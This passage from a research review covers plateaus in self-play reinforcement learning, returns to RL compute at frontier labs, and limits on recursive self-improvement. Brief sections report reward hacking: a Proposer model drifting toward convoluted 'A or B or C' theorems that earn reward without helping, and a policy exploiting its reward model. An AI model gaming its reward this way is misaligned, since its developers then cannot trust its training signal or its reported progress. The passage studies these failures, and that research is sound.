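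More than half of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain came from a single competition test, so differences of a point between rounds mean little. Still, none of the three models improved in the third round. Liu and colleagues attribute the stall to problems for which the model cannot write valid reasoning even when it has the answer. On one question about juggling, the model calculated 11 objects, but the answer key gave 13. In another attempt, it attached the 13 to reasoning that led to 11. About a tenth of the persistent failures came from errors in the answer key, which further rounds can't fix.

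Acikgoz and colleagues extended their tool-use training to five rounds. The smaller models typically peaked around the third, while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the end. They suggest that larger models take longer to reach their limit. But the 3-billion-parameter model gained much less in the first three rounds, rising from 44.0% to 48.5% on average, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 24.9% to 47.8%. The larger model's continued improvement may be due as much to slower learning as to a higher limit.

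Models that only relabel data show a similar pattern. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, report repeatedly retraining a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on answers it had labelled itself. Its score rose from 45.3% to 50.6% by the third round. Later rounds added little or lowered the score, which they attribute to wrong labels accumulating.

The amount of training in a round varies between studies. The Solver took 15 steps per round in Li and colleagues' experiments and 50 in Tool-R0.

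### A Guide against needless complexity

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer, with more than 200 rounds and over 6 billion generated tokens. They used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so wrong labels could not cause a stall.

The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed theorems, which ranged from school to undergraduate level. The Solver, the Proposer and a third role, the Guide, all started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. Each round had four steps:

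1. For every theorem still unsolved, the Proposer writes one simpler, related theorem.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at each original theorem and each new one, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores the new theorems for relevance and clarity.
4. The Solver trains on its correct proofs, except for theorems it proves more than half the time, and the Proposer trains on its own reward.

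The Proposer's reward for a theorem is

reward = (1 − s) × Guide score

where s is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero.

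Suppose the Solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, so 1 − s is 0.75. If the Guide gives the theorem 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, its score is 6 and the reward before rescaling is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. If the Proposer had added several unrelated alternatives to the conclusion, the reward would be zero, even if the theorem's difficulty suited the Solver.

Without the Guide, the Proposer drifted towards such theorems. After about 4 million rollouts, it began to produce many more theorems that the Solver could train on, but they were long and convoluted. Eventually, more than 80% of the conclusions had the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% in the original set, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long. The extra training material did not help the Solver prove more of the original theorems.

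With the Guide, the conclusions kept roughly their normal form, and the fitted asymptote was 67.1%, versus 65.5% without it. This gap is not much larger than the uncertainty of the fit. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the asymptote varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%. The run with the Guide was also ahead throughout training, which is better evidence that the Guide helps.

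The Guide relied on help from the researchers and another model. Bailey and colleagues trained it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so that it would give its scores in the right format. They wrote its scoring rules after a long trial run in which they read the Proposer's theorems, identified flaws and instructed the Guide to penalize them. The Guide can therefore catch the kinds of degeneration the researchers had seen, but it may miss new ones.

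Having the Proposer target unsolved theorems mattered more than having the Guide. In one test without the Guide, the Proposer wrote theorems from any area of mathematics, and the Solver did no better than with plain RL, which trained it only on the original theorems. When the Proposer wrote theorems aimed at particular unsolved ones, still without the Guide, the Solver clearly beat plain RL.

### What the long run achieved

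The full method's fitted asymptote was 7% higher than that of plain RL. Bailey and colleagues also found that the full method proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that plain RL had never proved in 4 million rollouts, though it took 8 million. This comparison is biased towards the full method, since a longer or second run of plain RL would probably also have proved some of these theorems. But the full method made steady progress on them from the start, so the extra rollouts alone don't explain its lead.

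After 6.3 million rollouts, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each (pass@4). The smaller model had trained on the same theorems and made more than a thousand attempts at each, and a theorem counted as solved if any attempt during the run succeeded. The result therefore doesn't show that the smaller model is the stronger prover in general.

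A cumulative score can't fall, so it would hide any forgetting. But the Solver's pass@8 on the original theorems also rose steadily, which suggests that it retained what it had learned. Bailey and colleagues did not test the Solver on a separate set of theorems, so the results do not show how much of the improvement carries over to new problems.

As the Solver got closer to proving an original theorem, it trained on more of the easier theorems written for that theorem. The easier theorems may have helped it make progress, but the same pattern would appear if the Solver were just getting better at that kind of mathematics. Stronger evidence that they helped is that theorems written without a particular target did not.

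### When either role stops changing

The simplest way to keep a Proposer from degenerating is not to train it. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, uses a fixed model in this role. When Bailey and colleagues tried this, the Solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems the fixed Proposer tended to write. The number of useful new theorems fell, and the method gradually turned into plain RL. It still beat plain RL overall, but did worse than self-play with a trained Proposer, whether or not that self-play included the Guide. In Tool-R0, freezing the Proposer lowered performance by 6.2 points.

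The Solver can also stall the loop. Bailey and colleagues tested CISPO, the loss function that Khatri and colleagues had chosen for its high asymptote. The Solver's entropy collapsed, and on most theorems its eight attempts either all succeeded or all failed. The Proposer's reward is zero in both cases, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The fitted asymptote was essentially the same as with CISPO and no self-play.

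Bailey and colleagues avoided this by choosing an objective that uses only correct proofs of the harder theorems. With this objective, entropy still fell in plain RL, though more slowly than with CISPO. In self-play it stayed stable, apparently because the new theorems kept the Solver's training varied. The two roles therefore depend on each other, since the Proposer needs a Solver with mixed results and the Solver needs new problems to keep its results mixed.

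### New wording, old problems

Li and colleagues argue instead that R-Zero declines because its questions only look diverse. The repetition penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so the Proposer can reuse questions from earlier rounds without a penalty. It can also change the story but keep the mathematics, for example by turning a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits into one about the wheels of different vehicles.

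During R-Zero's training, the repetition penalty fell while the questions became more repetitive. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones, and the share it classified as equivalent rose from 71% to 84%.

R-Diverse translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, then measures how similar the programs are. The Proposer loses reward if a program closely resembles any earlier one or is too similar to the earlier ones on average. The Solver also practises on some old questions to avoid forgetting. With R-Diverse, the share of equivalent questions fell only from 59% to 53%.

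The 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose in all five rounds and reached 52.6, compared with R-Zero's peak of 49.1. Removing the memory of earlier rounds lowered the final score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1 points.

The questions also became a little harder. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o supply answers to 200 questions from each round. Before self-play, the model solved 47.5% of the first round's questions and 39% of the fifth's. The final Solver solved 60.5% and 50.5%, respectively.

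Examples from outside the loop can widen the range of a Proposer's questions. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds of request each model produced. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 produced the most variety, with estimates of 12.0 and 11.1 kinds. When the Proposer could draw on all 175 requests in an existing set, the estimate was 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the set itself. A loop that starts with no data may therefore produce a narrow range of questions from its first round.

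### Measuring what a round adds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, argue that self-play stalls when a new round contains nothing the model has not already learned. To measure this, they train a small language model on the questions and answers of one round, then test how well it predicts the text of the next. The learnable information gain of round t is

gain = average loss on round t − average loss on round t − 1

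where the loss is high when the small model predicts a text badly. If the small model fits the earlier round exactly, this equals

KL( round t ‖ round t − 1 ) + entropy of round t − entropy of round t − 1

Suppose problems differ only in whether they are about algebra or geometry. One round has equal numbers of each, and the next is 90% algebra. The KL divergence is 0.37, but entropy also falls by 0.37 because the mix has narrowed, so the gain is zero. Going from 90% algebra back to equal numbers gives a gain of 0.88.

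Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4. The next table gives the results of eight attempts at each of 500 held-out problems. The researchers marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the answer key, which may lower all the scores.

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
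|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The model lost accuracy and variety. Wang and colleagues ran six methods for 15 rounds, including Absolute Zero and R-Diverse. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined with all six. In each case, information gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

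The measure is therefore useful as a warning, but a high value does not guarantee useful problems. A small language model may predict a convoluted theorem badly, which would count as new information even if the theorem taught the Solver nothing. When Wang and colleagues added outside problems after self-play had stalled, choosing problems that resembled the model's failures worked better than choosing problems only because they were new. This agrees with Bailey and colleagues' finding that new theorems helped only when the Proposer wrote them for unsolved theorems.

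The explanations from 2026 are largely compatible. A Proposer that recycles old problems also adds little information, and one that writes needlessly complex problems may add information that doesn't help. Wrong labels can worsen the decline but are unlikely to cause every stall, since the Proposer degenerated even with Lean's exact checks and Absolute Zero also declined.

### Higher ceilings and later stalls

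R-Diverse peaked higher and later than R-Zero. But Li and colleagues stopped after five rounds, and the decline in the 15-round run suggests that greater diversity only delays the stall.

Stopping training early preserves the gains but doesn't add to them. When Wang and colleagues stopped each of the six methods after two consecutive rounds of low information gain, average final accuracy was 46.3%, within one point of the best checkpoints, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. Their own method also gives more weight to unfamiliar problems and answers, which added 1.1 points over stopping alone. Outside problems added another 2.1 points, but the loop then no longer relied only on its own data.

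Only Bailey and colleagues estimated asymptotes. By their estimates, writing theorems for unsolved targets raised the asymptote, and the Guide probably raised it slightly further. Even with the Guide, the estimated asymptote is 67.1%, which would leave about 1,100 of the 3,323 theorems unproved however long the run continued.

That figure is projected from a sigmoid, a curve that always has a ceiling. Plain RL had proved 1,977 theorems. Even if the full method proved all of these and almost 10% of the theorems plain RL had missed, it had reached no more than about 63.5% after 8 million rollouts. The projection was fairly stable and fell by only 1.6% when the researchers left out the last 30% of the run.

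Some of the remaining theorems may have no proof. Software translated the original problems into Lean, a process that can introduce errors, and the researchers removed only those that a stronger prover could disprove or that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable. The ceiling may therefore come partly from the dataset, and partly from the Guide, which did not learn during the run. Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems to require a Guide that learns, because different theorems become useful stepping stones as the Solver improves.

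## What more RL compute buys at the frontier

The best-funded labs publish little about how their models respond to more reinforcement learning. Much of the public debate therefore relies on a few charts that OpenAI released with o1 and o3, two early reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford uses these charts to argue that RL gives poor returns on compute and that developers will soon be unable to afford much more of it.

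### Two slopes on OpenAI's charts

OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on AIME problems against the compute spent on RL during training, and against the inference compute the finished model used to write its answers. Both compute axes are logarithmic and span a factor of about 100, and the points in each plot lie close to a straight line. Over that range, more RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while more inference compute raised it from roughly 20% to 80%.

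The RL line is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute but about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

The o3 chart covers a longer range, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. The last tenfold increase is the difference between o1 and o3. Ord also found that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, which suggests that using ten times as much RL compute improves performance about as much as using three times as much inference compute. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so that comparison is consistent with his rule but doesn't test it.

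Ord also argues that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. When output lengths were equal, Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than the model it was probably built from. Most of its improvement came from writing up to 30 times as much. A developer pays for RL once, but for longer outputs every time someone uses the model.

### Why the first increases were cheap

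If RL uses a share s of the compute spent on pretraining, ten times more RL multiplies the total training compute by

(1 + 10s) / (1 + s)

| RL before the increase, relative to pretraining | Total before (pretraining = 1) | Total after | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 |

With log-linear returns, every row brings the same gain in the score. The first costs 9% more compute, and the third costs 450% more.

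In November 2025, Ord estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold while total training costs had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would multiply the whole training budget by a similar factor. He expected 10 or 100 times more RL might still bring "another jump or two" in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, but that scaling RL would no longer be cheap after that.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had described the same constraint in May 2025. *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months. It would catch up with total training compute, perhaps within a year, and could then grow no faster than that total, which was growing about fourfold a year. At Ord's slope of about 15 points per tenfold increase, growing RL compute tenfold every four months adds 45 points a year on a test like AIME, while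 growing it fourfold a year adds about 9.

### How large RL's share has become

DeepSeek has given some of the clearest figures on RL compute. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training R1-Zero took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, or roughly 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. Training R1 took about 80 more hours on the same GPUs, and preparing its supervised examples took 5,000 GPU-hours. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the total of 147,000 GPU-hours with 2.8 million for pretraining, a ratio of about 5%.

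Outside estimates of RL costs can be far off. Epoch AI had estimated that R1's RL cost about 20% as much as its pretraining. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* puts that RL cost at about $1 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Epoch AI uses for DeepSeek's pretraining, 147,000 GPU-hours would cost about $0.3 million.

| Model | RL compute | Relative to pretraining | Basis for the comparison |
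|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% | Published GPU-hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 GPU-hours | Under 1% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10^20 operations | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| o3 (OpenAI) | About ten times o1's | Unknown | OpenAI's chart, without absolute figures |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Over ten times its predecessor's | Roughly equal | xAI's statement and chart |

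The Nvidia and Microsoft models first learned from solutions generated by other reasoning models. Their small RL shares therefore leave out the RL that other developers had already used to train those reasoning models.

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and a chart in the launch video shows similar amounts of compute for pretraining and RL. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, citing xAI, reports a tenfold increase in RL compute over Grok 3. xAI says that performance rose smoothly during the run. But it had also made training six times more efficient and extended its checkable tasks well beyond mathematics and programming, so the improvement over Grok 3 cannot be attributed to compute alone.

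Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equal spending on the two stages by November 2025, though this is not a disclosed figure.

### How much a rollout can teach

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay Ord published with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, offers a possible reason for the poor returns. In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text by seeing which token came next. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 16 bits of information (one bit is the result of a fair coin toss). Ord puts the usual amount at about 3 bits, because a well-trained model can already predict much of the text.

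With a pass-or-fail verifier, the model learns a single result from a whole rollout. If the rollout passes with probability p, the result carries

−p · log2(p) − (1 − p) · log2(1 − p)

bits of information. This equals 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that a rollout might need a million tokens, which makes the gap a hundred times larger.

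Ord warns against reading too much into these ratios. They describe the most a model could learn from each token, and it may learn much less in either kind of training. Partial credit can convey more than one bit per rollout. Learning whether a program works may also be worth far more than learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

The ratio also can't explain the slope by itself. If each token of RL always yielded a thousandth as much information, reaching any given score would take a thousand times the compute. On a logarithmic axis, that shifts the line sideways but doesn't flatten it. The slope falls only if the information per token keeps shrinking during training, as it does when rollouts get longer. If their length grew in proportion to the number of rollouts completed, 100 times the compute would produce only ten times as many rollouts, which would halve the slope.

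Developers can counter this by collecting more information from each attempt. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on two new models, describes rollouts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. For the larger model, Xiaomi used 12.7% of its RL compute for a grader that compares the attempts in each group, so that two programs that pass the same tests can receive different rewards.

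Ord suggests that RL teaches narrow skills very well but adds little breadth, which would explain why it succeeds despite providing so little information. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) is consistent with this. The paper reports reasoning comparable to GPT-5's after an increase in the compute budget, but less world knowledge than leading proprietary models, which it attributes to less total training compute. This is weak support, because RL on reasoning tasks was unlikely to teach a model facts anyway. A better test would measure skills that the RL tasks did not cover.

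### How firm the factors are

The factor of 10,000 is rounded. On the o1 chart, accuracy rises from 33% to 66% over two tenfold increases in compute, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much compute. The o3 chart gives a factor of about 7,400. Both estimates are read from OpenAI's charts for a single mathematics competition, and OpenAI first published the o1 chart without numbers on the compute axes.

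Ord assumes that the points lie on the middle part of an S-shaped curve, so the charts show how much compute improvement takes over the measured range, but not where performance levels off.

The slope also depends on the training recipe. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026), a reply to Ord, objects that the data are thin and that algorithms have probably improved since o3. As an example, it cites Khatri and colleagues' comparison of recipes, in which scores rose more than twice as steeply with ScaleRL as with a GRPO recipe. If a better recipe doubled the slope on OpenAI's chart, the factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100, the same as for inference. But Khatri and colleagues used much less compute than OpenAI, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much its recipe could have been improved.

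The number of training tasks can also affect how much additional compute helps. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an agent trained to research questions and write reports. With 9,000 training tasks, the agent reached an average score of 68.3 on three tests after 140 steps, while an earlier system had needed 1,900 steps to reach 68.2. Further training on the same tasks brought no gain and sometimes lowered the score. With twice as many tasks, the average reached 69.4 after 280 steps. The gain is small, but an experiment that varied only compute would have suggested that the agent had stopped improving.

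Ord's comparison with generations of GPT models is much less certain than his slopes. He starts from a rule of thumb that each generation, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, used about 100 times more pretraining compute. He then treats 1,000 times more inference compute as equivalent to 100 times more training compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, he concludes that matching one GPT generation would take a million times more RL compute.

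Each step of this conversion adds uncertainty, and the last step squares any error from the one before. One of Ord's two sources for the figure of 1,000 is Jones's work on Hex, where each tenfold increase in training replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search. At that rate, 100 times more training replaces about 225 times more search, rather than 1,000, and the final result falls from a million to about 50,000.

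Even 50,000 times more RL would be unaffordable for a developer that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining, so Ord's conclusion that RL alone can't deliver another jump of this size holds even if his figure is much too high. The conclusion would be less secure if the slope were twice as steep, because the required increase in RL compute would then be 1,000 times on Ord's conversion and 225 times on the Hex figure.

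### Whether longer outputs stay expensive

Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's argument about inference. If a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, doing so often takes less extra compute than more RL would. But RL can also let a model solve tasks that it previously could not complete with any amount of inference. Many of these tasks need long outputs simply because they involve many steps.

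People disagree about how long the extra cost lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the overall cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of roughly five per year. Based on all its evidence, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

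Part of this decline comes from distilling large models into smaller ones. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the true decline may be slower. The decline makes last year's abilities affordable but doesn't lower the high initial price of new ones, so Ord's point about cost still holds at the frontier.

### Training curves from 2026

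Two companies have since published their own curves. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 grew log-linearly as the company trained the model with RL. Accuracy on held-out tasks also rose smoothly. Meta concludes that RL made the model more reliable without reducing the variety of its reasoning.

The log-linear curves show performance on the training problems, so memorisation could explain some of the rise. Meta also measured compute in training steps, which understates the compute used later in the run if rollouts get longer. Sixteen attempts per problem are too few to measure coverage. The held-out curve is better evidence that RL was still helping, but it does not show how close the run was to a ceiling.

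Muse Spark's training also suggests that gains from RL don't always require ever longer outputs. Meta penalised the model for thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by writing more, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, which reduced the compute per answer, and later improved further by writing more again.

Xiaomi reports that its larger model improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, during an RL run that cost $2.6 million. The smaller model improved from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. Scores generally rose with the number of tokens used, as Ord would expect. Separately, Xiaomi trained with four harnesses, the programs that let a model run commands and edit files, and tested with three others. The average score with those three rose from about 50% to 66%, so the skill carried over to software not used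 in training.

These sums are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that companies were preparing to spend on RL, according to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei in January 2025. Developers that still spend little on RL can make cheap early increases in RL compute, which Ord thinks the largest laboratories have almost used up.

### The forecast against events to September 2026

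Progress at the frontier did not visibly slow in the ten months after Ord's forecast. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose by about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025 and about 14 points a year in data up to September 2026. OpenAI was also still investing in larger runs. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it reported restarting its largest planned RL run on 28 August after a pause over safety.

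Neither fact refutes the forecast, which allowed for 10 or 100 times more RL. If total training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would have roughly tripled in those ten months, so a laboratory already using nearly as much compute for RL as for pretraining might not have completed even the first tenfold increase. OpenAI's plans show that it expected a larger run to be worth the money, but they don't show how much each tenfold increase in RL compute now improves performance.

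The index can't show whether returns to RL are diminishing either, because laboratories change several things between models. Meta says its new pretraining recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute that its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, needed for the same capabilities. New models may also use longer reasoning, better training tasks or a better RL algorithm. The index could rise steadily while returns to RL fell or rose, if the gains from these other sources changed in the opposite direction.

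Comparing finished models can be misleading about how much RL contributed, as Xiaomi's figures show. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19.0 on DeepSWE, and its successor scored 71.9. Xiaomi presents the new series as the result of scaling up RL, but the successor had already reached 58.4 before its main RL run began. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from earlier stages, which included training on examples of agents at work. If models trained with RL produced some of those examples, RL also contributed to that earlier gain, but through runs not included in the $2.6 million.

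## What training plateaus imply for open-ended improvement

A reinforcement-learning run is an inner loop that trains one model, usually with a fixed recipe, scoring procedure and source of tasks. In the outer loop, people design the next model, collect new tasks, build better verifiers and start another run. Nearly all the plateaus researchers have measured occurred within inner loops. Whether AI can keep improving without a fixed limit depends on the outer loop, where AI systems do a growing share of the work.

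Researchers use "self-improvement" for both bounded and open-ended improvement. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models run their own development, from collecting data to evaluating the result, and still calls it self-improvement if outside verifiers do the checking. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) is stricter. It separates bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the evaluator or the way it improves. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys study the bounded kind, so the literature contains little direct evidence about the open-ended kind.

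### The argument for a limit

A training loop can learn only from the tasks it has, improve only at what the score rewards, and reinforce only outputs that the base model can produce. If the tasks, score and base model are fixed, improvement must eventually stop. The experiments largely support this argument for a single run, but all three can change from one run to the next.

Having a Proposer write new tasks raised the fitted asymptote in Bailey and colleagues' Lean experiments. But training may also exhaust the range of tasks a generator can express. AdA, a Google DeepMind agent trained in a simulated 3D world, had 25 billion task variants to draw on. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that the novelty of what AdA learned still began to level off after about a month of training. Making the agent larger and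 adding more tasks each widened the range of situations it could handle.

The forum essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that an AI can't become good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that slow interaction with the real world is the only such source. This is plausible for running a company, which nobody can simulate realistically, but less plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate new problems and check the answers.

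Developers can also replace the score, for example with a retrained reward model or a larger set of unit tests. The new score needs a source of information, such as people, experiments or formal rules. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, self-improvement is strongest where the checks are strongest. They rank proof checkers highest and a model's assessment of itself lowest.

The base model can also improve between runs. RLVR may mostly make existing abilities more reliable, but the next run can start from a model that has more abilities. Shen and colleagues' better-pretrained chess models had higher fitted asymptotes. The obstacle to improving the base model is cost, as Ord argues it is for RL itself.

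*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) hypothesizes that sustained self-improvement requires a system to simulate its own workings well enough to target its changes, which current models can't do in the paper's formal sense. The paper observes that most autonomous loops level off quickly, and that even systems able to rewrite their own code depend on outside benchmarks. The plateaus are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because wrong labels, repeated tasks and falling entropy can all cause them even if no such threshold exists.

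### A series of S-curves

When one training recipe levels off, developers can switch to a better recipe, a larger model or new tasks. Progress after each switch may follow its own S-curve, while the best available result keeps rising. Jones's best Hex ratings rose this way but stopped at perfect play, so a series of S-curves can still have the same upper limit.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how a new approach can restart progress. Let x be the current level of capability and X the most that the current approach can reach. Further progress gets harder at the rate

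σ = β / (X − x)

where β sets how quickly research becomes less productive near the limit. Improvements amplify one another if the boost they give to later research exceeds σ. Burtsev calls the boost divided by σ the reproduction number, by analogy with an epidemic.

Suppose the capability limit X is 1, β is 2 and the boost is 5. The reproduction number is 2.5 at the start, 1 when capability x reaches 0.6, and 0.5 at 0.8. Self-amplification therefore ends at 0.6, well before capability reaches its limit. If a new architecture raises X to 2 at that point, the reproduction number rises to 3.5 and amplification resumes.

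It would take a long time to tell from the heights of the curves alone whether such a series has a ceiling. If every new approach adds 10 points, three of them add 30 and the total has no limit. If each adds 10% less than the one before, three add 27.1 and the total never exceeds 100. Noise could easily hide the difference after three approaches, but after ten the totals would be 100 and about 65.

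The effort needed to produce each new training curve provides earlier evidence of diminishing returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This gain accumulated across many training runs, so algorithms kept improving long after individual runs levelled off. But the effort behind it also grew. The paper cites estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the total supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

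This record shows no ceiling so far, but it suggests that each step takes more resources than the last. Economists have found the same pattern in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, reports a similar finding by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that AI progress has accelerated, but every unit of it has cost more research money. A clean test would hold staff and compute constant and see whether progress slows. No leading laboratory is likely to run it, so researchers have to estimate the answer.

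### Novelty that an observer can learn from

A system can produce new things forever without improving, so open-endedness needs a more careful definition. Hughes and colleagues define it for an observer who watches a sequence of items, such as successive versions of a game-playing program, and tries to predict later ones. The sequence is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** however much the observer has seen, there is always a later item that is harder to predict.
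- **Learnability:** seeing more of the sequence makes any given later item easier to predict.

The table gives an invented example that meets both. Prediction error rises along each row and falls down each column.

| Items seen so far | Error on item 20 | Error on item 30 | Error on item 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A television that shows random static lacks novelty, because the observer soon learns its statistics and later frames are no less predictable. If it instead keeps jumping to unrelated channels, it isn't learnable, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

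Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo open-ended for human observers because it kept finding strong moves that experts thought unlikely, and experts improved by studying them, although all of this happened within one game. A language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset. They also discuss POET, which trains agents on terrains that evolve alongside them. POET can solve terrains that direct training can't, but it will level off once its agents can handle every terrain its format can describe.

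The definition of open-endedness allows for a time limit. AdA was open-ended for about a month, so a system that plateaus may still have been open-ended until then. Whether the novelty it produced was useful depends on what the observer's error measures.

### Feedback, coverage and scale

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks how a closed system, which receives no new information from outside, could keep improving. He names three conditions:

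- **Feedback** must be informative and must stay aligned with what the outside observer wants.
- **Coverage** of experience must remain broad enough, so that the system keeps producing varied data.
- **Scale**, meaning capacity and compute, must be sufficient.

Schaul argues that only time and resources limit a model's improvement in a closed system if it has informative, aligned feedback, broad coverage of data and enough capacity. Most of the plateaus in RLHF and self-play involve a failure of one of these conditions. When a policy exploits its reward model, its feedback is no longer aligned, and when a Proposer recycles old questions, the training data loses coverage. Schaul judged in 2024 that no existing method of training language models had adequate feedback for a closed system.

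Schaul's example is an agent that writes mathematical statements and proofs, and earns a reward each time a proof checker verifies a new proof of a statement from a given collection. The agent also stores useful intermediate results, which may help it prove harder theorems and perhaps eventually the unsolved Riemann hypothesis. The checker never changes, but the stock of proved theorems can keep growing. A fixed verifier therefore doesn't have to limit improvement the way a fixed list of exam questions does, as long as it can check answers to problems of any difficulty. Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem.

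Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to write proofs that Lean checks, and reported that the system solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The result extended what a trained model could prove, but people chose the problems and designed the training.

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, has been applied to the outer loop. Language models propose changes to programs, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that one discovery sped up a calculation used in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. A large gain in one component can therefore produce a much smaller gain in the whole system. Such gains may also run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a calculation running at 50% of the hardware's potential can at most double in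 speed.

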